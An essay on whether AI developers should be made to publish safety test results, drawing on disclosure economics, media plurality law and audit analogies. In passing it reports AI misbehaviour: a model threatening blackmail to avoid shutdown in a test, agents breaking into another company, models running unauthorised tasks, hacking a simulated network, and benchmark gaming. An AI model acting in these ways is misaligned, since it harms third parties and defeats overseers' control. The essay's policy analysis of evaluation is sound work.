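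Another reason to require publication, rather than buy the results, is that the company knows more than the government. The government can't make an offer for a result it doesn't know exists, and it can't judge what a result is worth before seeing it. The company can also exaggerate how much publication would cost. A legal duty avoids this bargaining, and the state can enforce it by compelling testimony under oath, which no private buyer can do.

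Together these premises support a narrower duty than publishing all results. They make a strong case for publishing results on weapons, hacking and loss of control, where strangers would suffer most of the harm, and a weaker one for publishing the coding and office-work scores in a system card, which mainly concern paying customers. They also count against SB 53's apparent exemption for hacking by a human with the model's help, because the victims of such attacks are third parties too.

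### Silence as bad news

If customers treated a company's silence as an admission of bad results, a duty to publish would be unnecessary. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the contents but can say nothing. A buyer who sees no label concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would earn more by promising "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. The seller can't profit from vagueness, so every box is labeled with the exact number. The economist Paul Milgrom published a version of the argument the same year.

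The effect is called unravelling, and it occurs among competing sellers too. Suppose five developers have tested their models, and customers who knew the results would pay $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 a month for them. If no developer publishes, customers pay the average, $60. The developers with the $100 and $80 models publish their results to get a better price, and the average for the other three falls to $40. The developer with the $60 model then publishes too. The last two would now get $30 each, so the one with the $40 model publishes, and customers can work out that the only silent developer has the worst model.

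Grossman assumes that sellers can't lie, and SB 53 already forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. If unravelling worked for AI, with companies disclosing their results because the public would take silence as bad news, that prohibition would be enough, and a duty to publish would add compliance costs without any benefit. The long system cards that companies issued before any law required them partly fit the theory. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic even raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour.

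### Why unravelling fails for frontier AI

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a research review, lists eight assumptions behind the unravelling result. Several of them fail for frontier AI, including the assumptions that sellers know the quality of their own product and that buyers know sellers have this knowledge. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses the case in which some sellers have never tested their products.

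The example can be extended with five untested developers, whose models customers value at $60 each, the average for an unknown model. The developers with the $100, $80 and $60 models still publish. The five untested developers and the two with the $40 and $20 models stay silent, and the average value of their seven models is about $51. The developer with the $20 model now earns $51 by staying silent, and the one with the $40 model has no reason to publish either. Polinsky and Shavell write that companies with bad results can "ride on the coattails" of companies that have no results.

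Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report in 2025 shows how hard it can be to interpret a developer's silence. According to Transformer, outsiders could not tell for weeks whether Google had run any safety tests. The company might have had bad results, good results it had not written up, or none at all. Even a developer that has tested thoroughly knows only the minimum of what its model can do, whereas Grossman's seller knows exactly how many apples he has.

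Unravelling also depends on buyers who will pay more for a safer product. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that a business customer will pay too little to reduce the catastrophic risk its supplier creates, because the customer bears only a tiny share of that risk, as it does of the harm from its own greenhouse gas emissions. The post's writer replied that customers also dislike models that run unauthorised tasks on their computers, and that such behaviour can be an early sign of something worse. Both points seem right, so market pressure should lead developers to publish results about reliability much more readily than results about biological weapons.

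The theory also assumes a single scale of quality on which every buyer prefers more to less, but AI models have no such scale. A high hacking score alarms a government but may attract a security firm that wants a capable tool. A company may therefore advertise its model's dangerous abilities and stay quiet about weak safeguards, and readers can't infer much from either choice.

Buyers may also fail to notice when a company withholds results, or may blame the company that publishes them. Dranove and Jin observe that restaurants usually did not display their hygiene reports until regulation forced them to, even though diners could have assumed the worst about those that didn't. Another commenter on the forum post complained that newspapers vilified Claude after Anthropic published tests in which the model blackmailed people, and that Anthropic suffered for being open. Other commenters disagreed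 about whether Anthropic's own marketing was to blame. If the press punishes companies that publish and ignores those that don't, companies have an incentive to withhold their results, the opposite of the incentive Grossman described.

Bad news about one product can also reduce demand for a whole industry's products. This gave even the makers of less harmful cigarettes a reason to keep quiet about long-term harm. An AI company with the safest result on a weapons test might similarly withhold it, expecting customers and legislators to remember only that AI models can help make weapons.

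Companies may also stay silent because disclosure is costly, which would count against a legal duty to publish. Dranove and Jin report that when cost is the only reason for silence, mandatory disclosure is wasteful because the information costs society more than it is worth. Writing up a frontier safety test probably costs little compared with running it, so cost seems to be a minor reason here. It would matter more if the law required companies to publish every transcript.

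### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

A legal duty to publish could remedy all of these failures for results that already exist. The most serious economic objection is that a company that must publish whatever it finds may choose not to run new tests. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

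Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, state the objection as a paradox: a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result, so the seller tests and publishes to dispel that suspicion. When disclosure is mandatory, buyers can infer that a law-abiding seller that says nothing has no results to report, so the seller can avoid bad news by not testing.

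Polinsky and Shavell study a case in which testing costs some companies more than others. In their model, a company compares its expected profit with and without a test. The table uses invented figures that fit the model. In this example, half of all AI models are low-risk and half are high-risk, and customers can't tell which is which until a developer publishes a result. A test costs half of the developers $3 million and the other half $9 million.

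| Developer's profit before the cost of the test | With a duty to publish | Without a duty |
|---|---|---|
| The test shows low risk | $16 million | $16 million |
| The test shows high risk | $1 million | $4 million, by staying silent |
| Average profit if it tests | $8.5 million | $10 million |
| Profit if it doesn't test | $6.25 million | $4 million |
| Gain from testing | $2.25 million | $6 million |

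Without a duty to publish, a developer gains $6 million from testing, so the half of developers whose tests cost $3 million run them. A duty cuts the gain to $2.25 million, which is less than the cost, so nobody tests. The gain falls because a developer can no longer hide a bad result, and because a developer that doesn't test no longer looks suspicious, which raises its profit from $4 million to $6.25 million.

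More testing does not always leave society better off, however. Without a duty to publish, customers learn of more good results, but they never see the bad ones and they distrust untested models more than they should. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they found no simple rule for telling which will be. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) had earlier concluded that voluntary disclosure makes the incentive to acquire information too strong, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. Society loses little if a duty discourages tests that only help a company win customers from a rival, but it loses much more if the duty discourages tests that lead developers to repair safeguards.

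The objection applies to frontier AI with some changes. In the model, customers themselves suffer the harm, so test results strongly affect sales. If AI customers give little weight to catastrophic risk, good and bad results produce similar revenue. Sales then give a developer little reason to test under either rule, so a duty to publish can't weaken that incentive much. But bad results can still bring hostile press coverage or new regulation, and a company can avoid both by not running the test.

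Developers would also still have some reasons to test under a publication rule. OpenAI's debugging test measures how much its model can help the company's own researchers, and a company selling a security product needs to know how well it finds flaws. The danger that a rule would discourage testing is greatest for expensive tests with little commercial use, such as trials of how far a model helps novices with weapons. The forum post adds in a footnote that a duty to publish safety research might lead companies to relabel it as capabilities work or do less of it.

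Requiring companies to publish test results could discourage testing. This risk is greater under SB 53 than under European law, because a company that feared publication could write a safety framework that promises fewer tests. Economic models show that this effect can occur, but they don't estimate how large it would be for AI.

### Requiring the tests as well

The natural reply is to make testing compulsory too, as the EU's AI Act does. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require companies to disclose what they find. But they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test how well a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but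 not how poisonous the smoke is.

AI regulators face a harder version of this problem, because a test's outcome depends so much on how well the testers draw out the model's abilities. A company can run a required weapons test with poor prompts and few attempts, and truthfully publish a reassuring score. The European code's standards for staff, computing power and time cover only the resources that go into testing, and a company can meet them without trying very hard to make its model do something dangerous. To check the result, a regulator would need experts who could repeat the test.

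Requiring the wrong tests also does harm. The $10 million test in the first example is worth requiring because it brings benefits of $26 million. If rivals and the public gained only $2 million between them, the law would force a company to spend $10 million on a result worth $8 million in total. Regulators seldom know these figures, so they may require tests that aren't worth their cost or fail to require tests that are. Dranove and Jin also cite theoretical work showing that when a law requires companies to disclose one aspect of quality, they may invest in that aspect and neglect the rest. For example, a developer that had to publish its biology scores might spend less on detecting deception.

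Compulsory tests could also burden small companies more than large ones. A $4 million shortfall means little to a developer with billions in revenue but could be serious for a small one. A revenue threshold like the one in the American laws would protect smaller companies from this expense but would leave some frontier models untested.

Making developers pay for any harm they cause could also encourage testing, but it works less well for catastrophes. Polinsky and Shavell find that under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was, disclosure rules make no difference to customers, who expect full compensation. The company still wants to know the risk, since it bears the cost. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so it would still have too little reason to look for the worst dangers.

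A government can also run the tests itself, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. The public then pays for the information it uses, and a developer can't avoid a bad result by declining to test. But British companies choose whether to share their models, so one that feared publication could refuse. To prevent that, the state would need a legal right to test models, such as the European Commission now has.

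## Diverse and balanced information, and the comparison with news media

The public-good argument concerns how much information exists and how many people can use it, so one thorough report from the developer could satisfy it. Another argument for mandatory publication concerns the sources of that information. Citizens live with the effects of AI and vote for the people who regulate it, so they need to hear about its dangers from several independent sources that don't all lean the same way. At present, most of what they can learn about a new model's dangers comes from the company that sells it. Many democracies have laws that protect a range of voices in the news, and on this argument the law should do something similar for AI by requiring companies to publish their safety results.

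### Parts of the argument in the AI debate

Nobody seems to have fully compared AI evaluations with media policy, but writers on AI have made parts of the case. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) named limited diversity among evaluators as a problem. They listed six outside organisations that tested frontier models for large-scale risks, but could name partners for only two. These testers seemed to look only at extreme dangers and neglect wider social harm.

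AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) comes closest to a plurality argument. The forum, an association of twelve testing organisations, wrote the open letter in response to AI companies' promises to embed evaluators (outside researchers who work inside the company). It asks companies to admit several organisations with differing viewpoints and let them tell the public where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

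People have long disagreed about whether citizens need such information at all. In the 1920s the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that ordinary people could not follow the details of modern government and should leave them to experts. The philosopher John Dewey replied that people need not investigate for themselves, but must be able to judge how the findings bear on their common concerns. A paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute applies this debate to events where members of the public try to make AI models misbehave. Drawing on interviews with 28 practitioners, it distinguishes feedback that improves a product from feedback that serves public oversight, and associates the second kind with free speech and a free press. The plurality argument depends on Dewey being right, while Lippmann's view supports reporting to experts alone.

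The claim that companies dominate what people know about their models has good support. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that frontier companies largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees. Several of these researchers work for organisations that promote or carry out outside evaluation, so they have a stake in its wider use. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers report least where bad findings could damage their reputation or invite regulation. Universities also have ties to the industry. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for big technology companies or received their funding.

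### What media policy does

News is a public good in the economic sense too, but media law also aims to stop any single owner, advertiser or government from controlling what people hear. Legislators can protect plurality among outlets by limiting how much of the market one company holds, without restricting how partisan each outlet is. A town with one socialist and one conservative newspaper has this kind of plurality. Legislators can also require balance within each outlet, so that even a town's only television channel gives fair room to opposing views.

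Germany uses both methods. In 1961 its Federal Constitutional Court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government from running a national television channel and held that neither the state nor any one social group may dominate broadcasting. Public broadcasters answer to councils that include representatives of churches, trade unions and other groups. In 2014 the court limited politicians and officials to a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a national broadcaster.

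The court had extended the principle to private channels in 1981, holding that legislators must secure diversity there too and can't just trust the market to produce it. The German states' media treaty presumes that a company has dominant power over opinion if its channels reach an average of 30% of the television audience over a year. The company must then stop expanding or take other steps, such as giving airtime to independent producers. Households fund public broadcasters through a compulsory contribution, which makes them less dependent on advertisers and government budgets.

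American law treats broadcasters and newspapers differently. The Federal Communications Commission's fairness doctrine required stations to cover controversial public issues and give opposing views a fair hearing. In 1964 a Pennsylvania radio station broadcast an attack on the writer Fred Cook and refused him free time to reply. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld the doctrine and Cook's right to answer. It reasoned mainly that far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government could require licence holders to share them. The commission abandoned the doctrine in 1987, arguing that outlets had multiplied and that stations were avoiding controversial subjects to escape the duty.

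The Supreme Court reached the opposite result for newspapers in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader, was running for the Florida legislature when the *Miami Herald* criticised him in editorials. A Florida law entitled him to a free reply in the paper. The court acknowledged the argument that a few owners controlled much of the press, but it struck the law down because the government may not dictate what editors print. It also warned that editors might avoid controversy if they had to give space to any candidate they criticised.

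### Costs and funders

Safety findings are like news in that they take far more work to produce than to read or repeat. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the investigators planned two days at OpenAI but spent six there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Anyone can now read their findings for free. Similarly, a newspaper may spend months on an investigation that its rivals summarise within an hour.

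Funders can also influence both news and evaluation results. Newspapers depend on owners and advertisers for money, and some evaluators depend on the companies they examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to be its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

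Charitable funding also has problems. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the forum's members grew out of the same network of funders concerned with existential risk, and that staff move between these organisations and the industry. One METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, adds that the same sources often fund both evaluators and the policy groups that campaign for laws requiring evaluations. These ties could motivate bias, but they don't show that any particular result is wrong. Media law doesn't require proof of bias. Germany's limit on audience share, for example, applies to a company whether or not it has ever slanted the news.

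Kalkar and colleagues want a fund to collect money from companies and pay the evaluators, so that no evaluator works directly for the company it examines. Germany's broadcasting contribution separates journalists from their funders in a similar way. A government laboratory, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, also avoids dependence on company money, but governments have their own interests, including attracting AI investment. A single official laboratory would not provide plurality by the standard the German court applied to Adenauer's channel.

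### A developer is the subject, not the reporter

A system card is a developer's report on itself, so it has more in common with a politician's account of her own record than with a newspaper, which mostly reports on other people. Readers don't expect such an account to be balanced, and media laws protect the people who check it rather than requiring balance. In AI, the counterparts of news outlets are third-party evaluators, government laboratories, academics and journalists. A law requiring OpenAI to publish more of its results would give these groups more to work with, but it wouldn't increase their number.

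The American rulings therefore apply less directly than they seem to. A law that made METR give equal space to OpenAI's critics and defenders would resemble the Florida law that the Supreme Court struck down. A law that made OpenAI publish its own test results would compel a different kind of speech, and courts may judge it by a different legal standard.

Reporters usually ask the subject of a story for comment, but the subject can't normally edit the story. Evaluators often lack this independence. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about the results. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. But two people familiar with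 the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

The companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve whole reports. METR and Redwood said that OpenAI's comments had led them to edit the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report, but that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that, in making some decisions, they had considered the risk that developers might stop inviting evaluators after serious incidents.

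### Control of access

A company also controls whether evaluators can see an unreleased model. If a politician refuses to talk to a reporter, the reporter can interview the politician's colleagues and read public records, but an evaluator whom the company turns away has no comparable way to test the model. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who worries that he will lose both a job offer from the company and an invitation to the next evaluation if he writes a critical report. Bak-Coleman argues that the forum's written standard for independence can't remove the pressure that comes from wanting future access.

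The reasoning in *Red Lion* applies here in an altered form. Broadcast frequencies were scarce in 1969, and the government allocated them. Access to unreleased models is also scarce, but the company under examination decides who gets it. If that scarcity justifies a legal duty, the natural one would be to give several outsiders access, since any number of people can write about a model once they have tested it.

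Even when outside reviewers have access, the terms of their agreement may keep the findings private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. It also describes a clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings while still disclosing the review's purpose and dates. A developer could use such a clause and still comply with a law that only required companies to reveal whether outsiders had taken part. The American transparency reports go little further, because they need not include the third party's conclusions.

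### Claims that a second test can settle

A range of viewpoints matters in political news partly because no experiment can settle whether a tax is fair. Many claims in a system card are easier to check. When OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the equivalent of 32 of 41 bugs, a second team with the same model, tasks and settings could repeat the test, and readers would learn more from a careful repetition than from many commentaries on the original score.

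Rivals can provide such a check. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes an August 2025 exchange in which each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some concerning behaviour, especially in helping with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models respected the order of priority among instructions well but were weaker at resisting jailbreaks. Competitors, like rival newspapers, have a reason to look for each other's faults. But they also share an interest in the industry's reputation, so their exchange can't replace testing by people outside the industry.

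Repetition also has limits. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluators tested, and that an updated model needs a new review. Some statements in a card are also judgements rather than measurements. When Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk for Mythos 5.1, it was weighing incidents, and experts could reasonably disagree about how important those incidents were. The comparison with political news is more useful for such judgements, because readers benefit from hearing experts who start from different assumptions.

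### Many reports from one method

Several reports provide little diversity if they share a mistake. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if all five use the same questions, and there is a 10% chance that a flaw in those questions hides the ability, then the chance that all five miss it is at least 10%. Adding more evaluators who use the same questions would not reduce it below 10%.

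Researchers test for scheming by looking for signs that a model secretly pursues its own aims. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute criticised many of these tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute compared them to 1970s studies in which excited researchers misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language. Scheming studies that all lack control conditions would not give readers independent reasons to worry, however many were published.

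Evaluators can also share assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who warn of an ideological "monoculture" because evaluators and company staff often belong to the same social networks and think about AI risks in similar ways. Kalkar and colleagues argue that current American laws and bills reinforce this by focusing on catastrophic risks, and that testers should also study how AI affects work, services and people with disabilities. Their proposal would broaden the subjects that evaluators cover, but it would not by itself give readers a second opinion on a biological weapons test, because perhaps only a few specialists have the necessary skills.

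The number of names on a report can overstate the number of independent sources behind it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In all three, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Britain and Singapore led a 2025 test of AI agents, for which Kenyan researchers designed tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili. The study found no record of Kenya running any models.

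Adan and colleagues conclude that independent evaluators must be able to choose their methods and communicate their findings without undue influence, run and repeat the tests, and continue the work over time. In the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, teams that designed a test but didn't control the computers, funding or model access it needed never had more than partial independence. The researchers worked from published documents, so they may have missed some informal influence, but their distinction between participation and independence helps in reading any report that lists many partners.

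A shared test can also change what developers build. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which AI companies compete for scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The companies gradually learned what each benchmark rewarded and invested in those abilities rather than in what customers needed. Keeping the test questions private brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further apart on a few. The researchers present these results as hypotheses, since the simulation's structure partly determines them. If real developers respond the same way, a law that made every company publish the same few scores could leave readers with comparable scores that become less and less useful as measures of safety.

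### Balance between unequal evidence

Balance can mislead when the evidence is much stronger on one side. In *Balance as Bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it. Scientists were not nearly so evenly divided. The reporters had followed a professional norm of fairness, but they gave readers a false picture of the science.

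The same could happen with AI safety results. A reporter could "balance" the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra repeatedly broke into the British institute's simulated network by quoting a commentator who had run no tests and doubted that AI can hack networks. Readers would know less about the model than if the article had described only the test and its limits. A legal duty of balance might encourage the same mistake, because it is easier for an official to measure the space given to each side than to judge the evidence.

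But the climate comparison applies only where the evidence is lopsided. Leicht says AI evaluations have a "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that can be seen as either animal. When a model behaves dangerously under special conditions, worried readers notice the behaviour, while sceptics notice that the testers set up the conditions. In one Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair if he shut it down. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that researchers can easily steer a model to produce a headline. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, told Transformer that he wanted to educate people about the risks by creating a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". The two men agreed that the behaviour had occurred but disagreed about what it meant, so a fair article would explain both views.

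Evaluators can represent such disagreements without giving every side equal space. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators link each conclusion to its evidence, explain conflicting results, and separate the tests they planned in advance from those they added later. Unresolved disputes between a company and its evaluators over a finding would stay visible in the record. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to decide, so that a company couldn't avoid a bad result by withholding information.

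### What attention rewards

Even with many independent evaluators, the public might hear mainly about the most dramatic results. Leicht argues that the press and social media reward findings about frightening new abilities, which pressures evaluators to look for them. How often a model misbehaves matters greatly for safety, but Leicht says the headline is almost as good when a model misbehaves 1% of the time as when it does so half the time. Careful studies of how models tend to behave therefore get less attention than demonstrations of what they can be made to do.

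Developers may benefit too, because a worrying result can also serve as advertising. Leicht points out that companies can promote such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature in a system card. He fears that people will come to see evaluators as part of the industry's publicity and then ignore a serious warning. The coverage of Anthropic's blackmail test fits his account. According to Transformer, most articles failed to emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail by closing off the model's other options one by one.

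Leicht does not measure the effect he argues for, and he wrote when OpenAI's o1 was a current model. Since then, dangerous behaviour has become more damaging to developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company can still advertise a high hacking score to security firms, but it is unlikely to want to advertise that its agents attack third parties. The attention incentive probably remains strongest for tests of ability, where a result can look alarming even though nobody has been hurt.

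Mandatory publication could reduce one part of this problem, because a company that had to publish every planned test could no longer present only its favourite results. Journalists would still choose what to report. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), which models media pressure on developers, notes that many commentators are overly enthusiastic or overly critical about AI. But a reader who doubted a headline could look up the full result, including how often the reported behaviour occurred and how hard the testers had tried to produce it.

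### Company accounts and drug trials

Company accounts are a closer comparison than newspapers, because companies write their own accounts, just as AI developers write their own evaluation reports. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which proposes a method for independent evaluation, argues that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products for the same reason that firms can't audit their own accounts. Under accounting law, the company still prepares its own accounts, following common standards, and an external auditor examines the records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair.

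Listed companies normally pay their own auditors, so American law restricts the relationship in other ways. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. An accounting firm also can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. Bak-Coleman finds that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard is weaker because its employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture would also clearly be a problem under a rule like the one for auditors.

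If AI evaluation results were treated like company accounts, developers would publish them in a standard form and an outsider would have the right to inspect the evidence. Illinois will require something like this from 2028. But an audit checks the developer's report without providing a competing one. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests it describes and reported them correctly without considering whether different tests would have shown more danger.

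A drug company usually designs and pays for the trials of its own product, but American law requires it to register most trials beyond the earliest phase, list the outcomes it will measure, and post the results on a public website. Companies have often posted results late, but registration still lets outsiders see when a company has dropped an awkward outcome. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar rule requiring AI evaluators to record their questions, methods and evidence before testing begins and to explain any later change.

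The second feature is that other researchers can study a drug once it is on sale. They can run their own trials or collect patient records without the manufacturer's permission, which makes them a second source. Outsiders can test a released AI model in the same way, but companies may suspend their accounts, and they can't normally obtain the version without safeguards. They can't independently test unreleased models. Publishing the developer's own report therefore gives the public more information but still only one source, because a second source would need access to the model.

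### Access for a second source

OpenAI's recent agreements with outside assessors show how far voluntary access can go towards diversity. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, the company named four of them, and it told readers that it wanted an ecosystem with "diverse expertise and approaches". thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms:

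| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by studying the model's internal workings | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
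| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run, with a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Lasts six weeks and can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

The four outside assessors use different methods, but they also mostly examine different subjects. Apollo and METR both look for misaligned behaviour, while each of the other subjects has only one outside assessor. The public therefore gets wider coverage rather than several opinions on the same finding. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

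Some of the terms do protect independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how each removal affects its conclusions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff the assessors can speak to. The magazine discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that their access falls well short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

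In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR employee-level access, but the small size of METR's team may be a greater obstacle than permission. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, while METR has six people at Anthropic. Those six would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Having several rival teams would make this shortage worse in the short term, because three teams of two would each see less than one team of six.

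A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on invitations, but current laws mostly do not grant one. According to Kalkar and colleagues, California passed SB 813 in September 2026 to designate independent verification organisations, but the law does not require developers to use them. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) suggest building a more diverse market for evaluations through accreditation, public tools and help connecting evaluators with AI companies. These measures would increase the supply of evaluators, but a company with something to hide could still decline to work with them.

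For released models, legal protection may matter more than invitations. In March 2024, the Knight First Amendment Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith researchers who test their models. More than 350 people signed it, according to Stanford HAI, an AI research institute. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) describes how, without such protection, many researchers never report the flaws they find, or they tell only one developer when the same flaw affects several.

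A duty to publish would help these outsiders, though it would not make them independent. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* found that third-party evaluators often produce the most thorough work on bias and sensitive content, but are held back where developers disclose nothing. If a company published its methods as well as its scores, an outside team could repeat the tests on the released model and choose different tests where it found gaps. If the company published only its conclusions, the team would have almost nothing to check, so the plurality argument supports publishing methods more strongly than publishing conclusions.

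Plurality also conflicts with the companies' wish to protect their secrets. According to the Reuters report, one measure under discussion in October 2026 would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks to a rival less likely, but no evaluator could then examine two companies' unreleased models side by side, as a reporter covering an election can follow both candidates.

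## The case for reporting to governments and vetted experts only

A thorough evaluation report helps everyone who reads it, including people who want to misuse the model. More cautious writers therefore see a wider readership as partly a danger, not only the benefit described in the arguments from public goods and plurality. They want officials and vetted experts to receive full results, including those for versions of a model without safeguards, while everyone else gets at most a summary.

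The case for restricted reporting is strongest when readers differ in what they can do with the details. Suppose testers find that an unreleased model can break into control software used by many water companies. The software's maker needs to know the exact flaw to repair it, and a cybersecurity agency needs to know which companies to warn. Most citizens can't act on those details, and one sentence saying that the model can break into some industrial systems would tell them most of what they need. An attacker would gain as much from the details as the software's maker. If the repair takes six weeks and the AI developer publishes the details at once, attackers have six weeks to use the flaw. Because publication can't be undone, it is safer to start with a confidential report, which officials can release later.

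Companies may also be more candid in private. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists damage to reputation and legal liability among the reasons a developer might not want to share results. It adds that a legal obligation to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, as the economic models of disclosure also predict. Confidential reporting avoids bad publicity, so it should discourage testing less than public reporting, though it would still discourage a company that is more worried about the regulator than the press.

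### Misuse, spoiled tests and faster rivals

A public evaluation report can help attackers choose the most capable model, learn which steps it can help with, and find out which safeguards failed. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that leaked details of a model's safeguards could help people get round them. The test questions may also be hazardous, especially in subjects that bear on national security. But the danger depends heavily on the level of detail. Once a model is on sale, attackers can learn little from a bare score that they couldn't learn by trying the model, but they can learn much more from a description of an unrepaired flaw, even without access to the model that found it.

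Published test questions can also end up in a later model's training data, which researchers call contamination. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming competition site but none of ten recent ones. The sample is tiny, but the gap suggests the model had memorised the older answers.

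In a safety test, contamination can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and a test contains 1,000 of them. If the evaluator publishes 400 and the developer trains the model to refuse exactly those, it will refuse all 400 and about 540 of the other 600. Its score rises to 94%, although it is no better at refusing a new request. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a model that has memorised the answers looks more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is.

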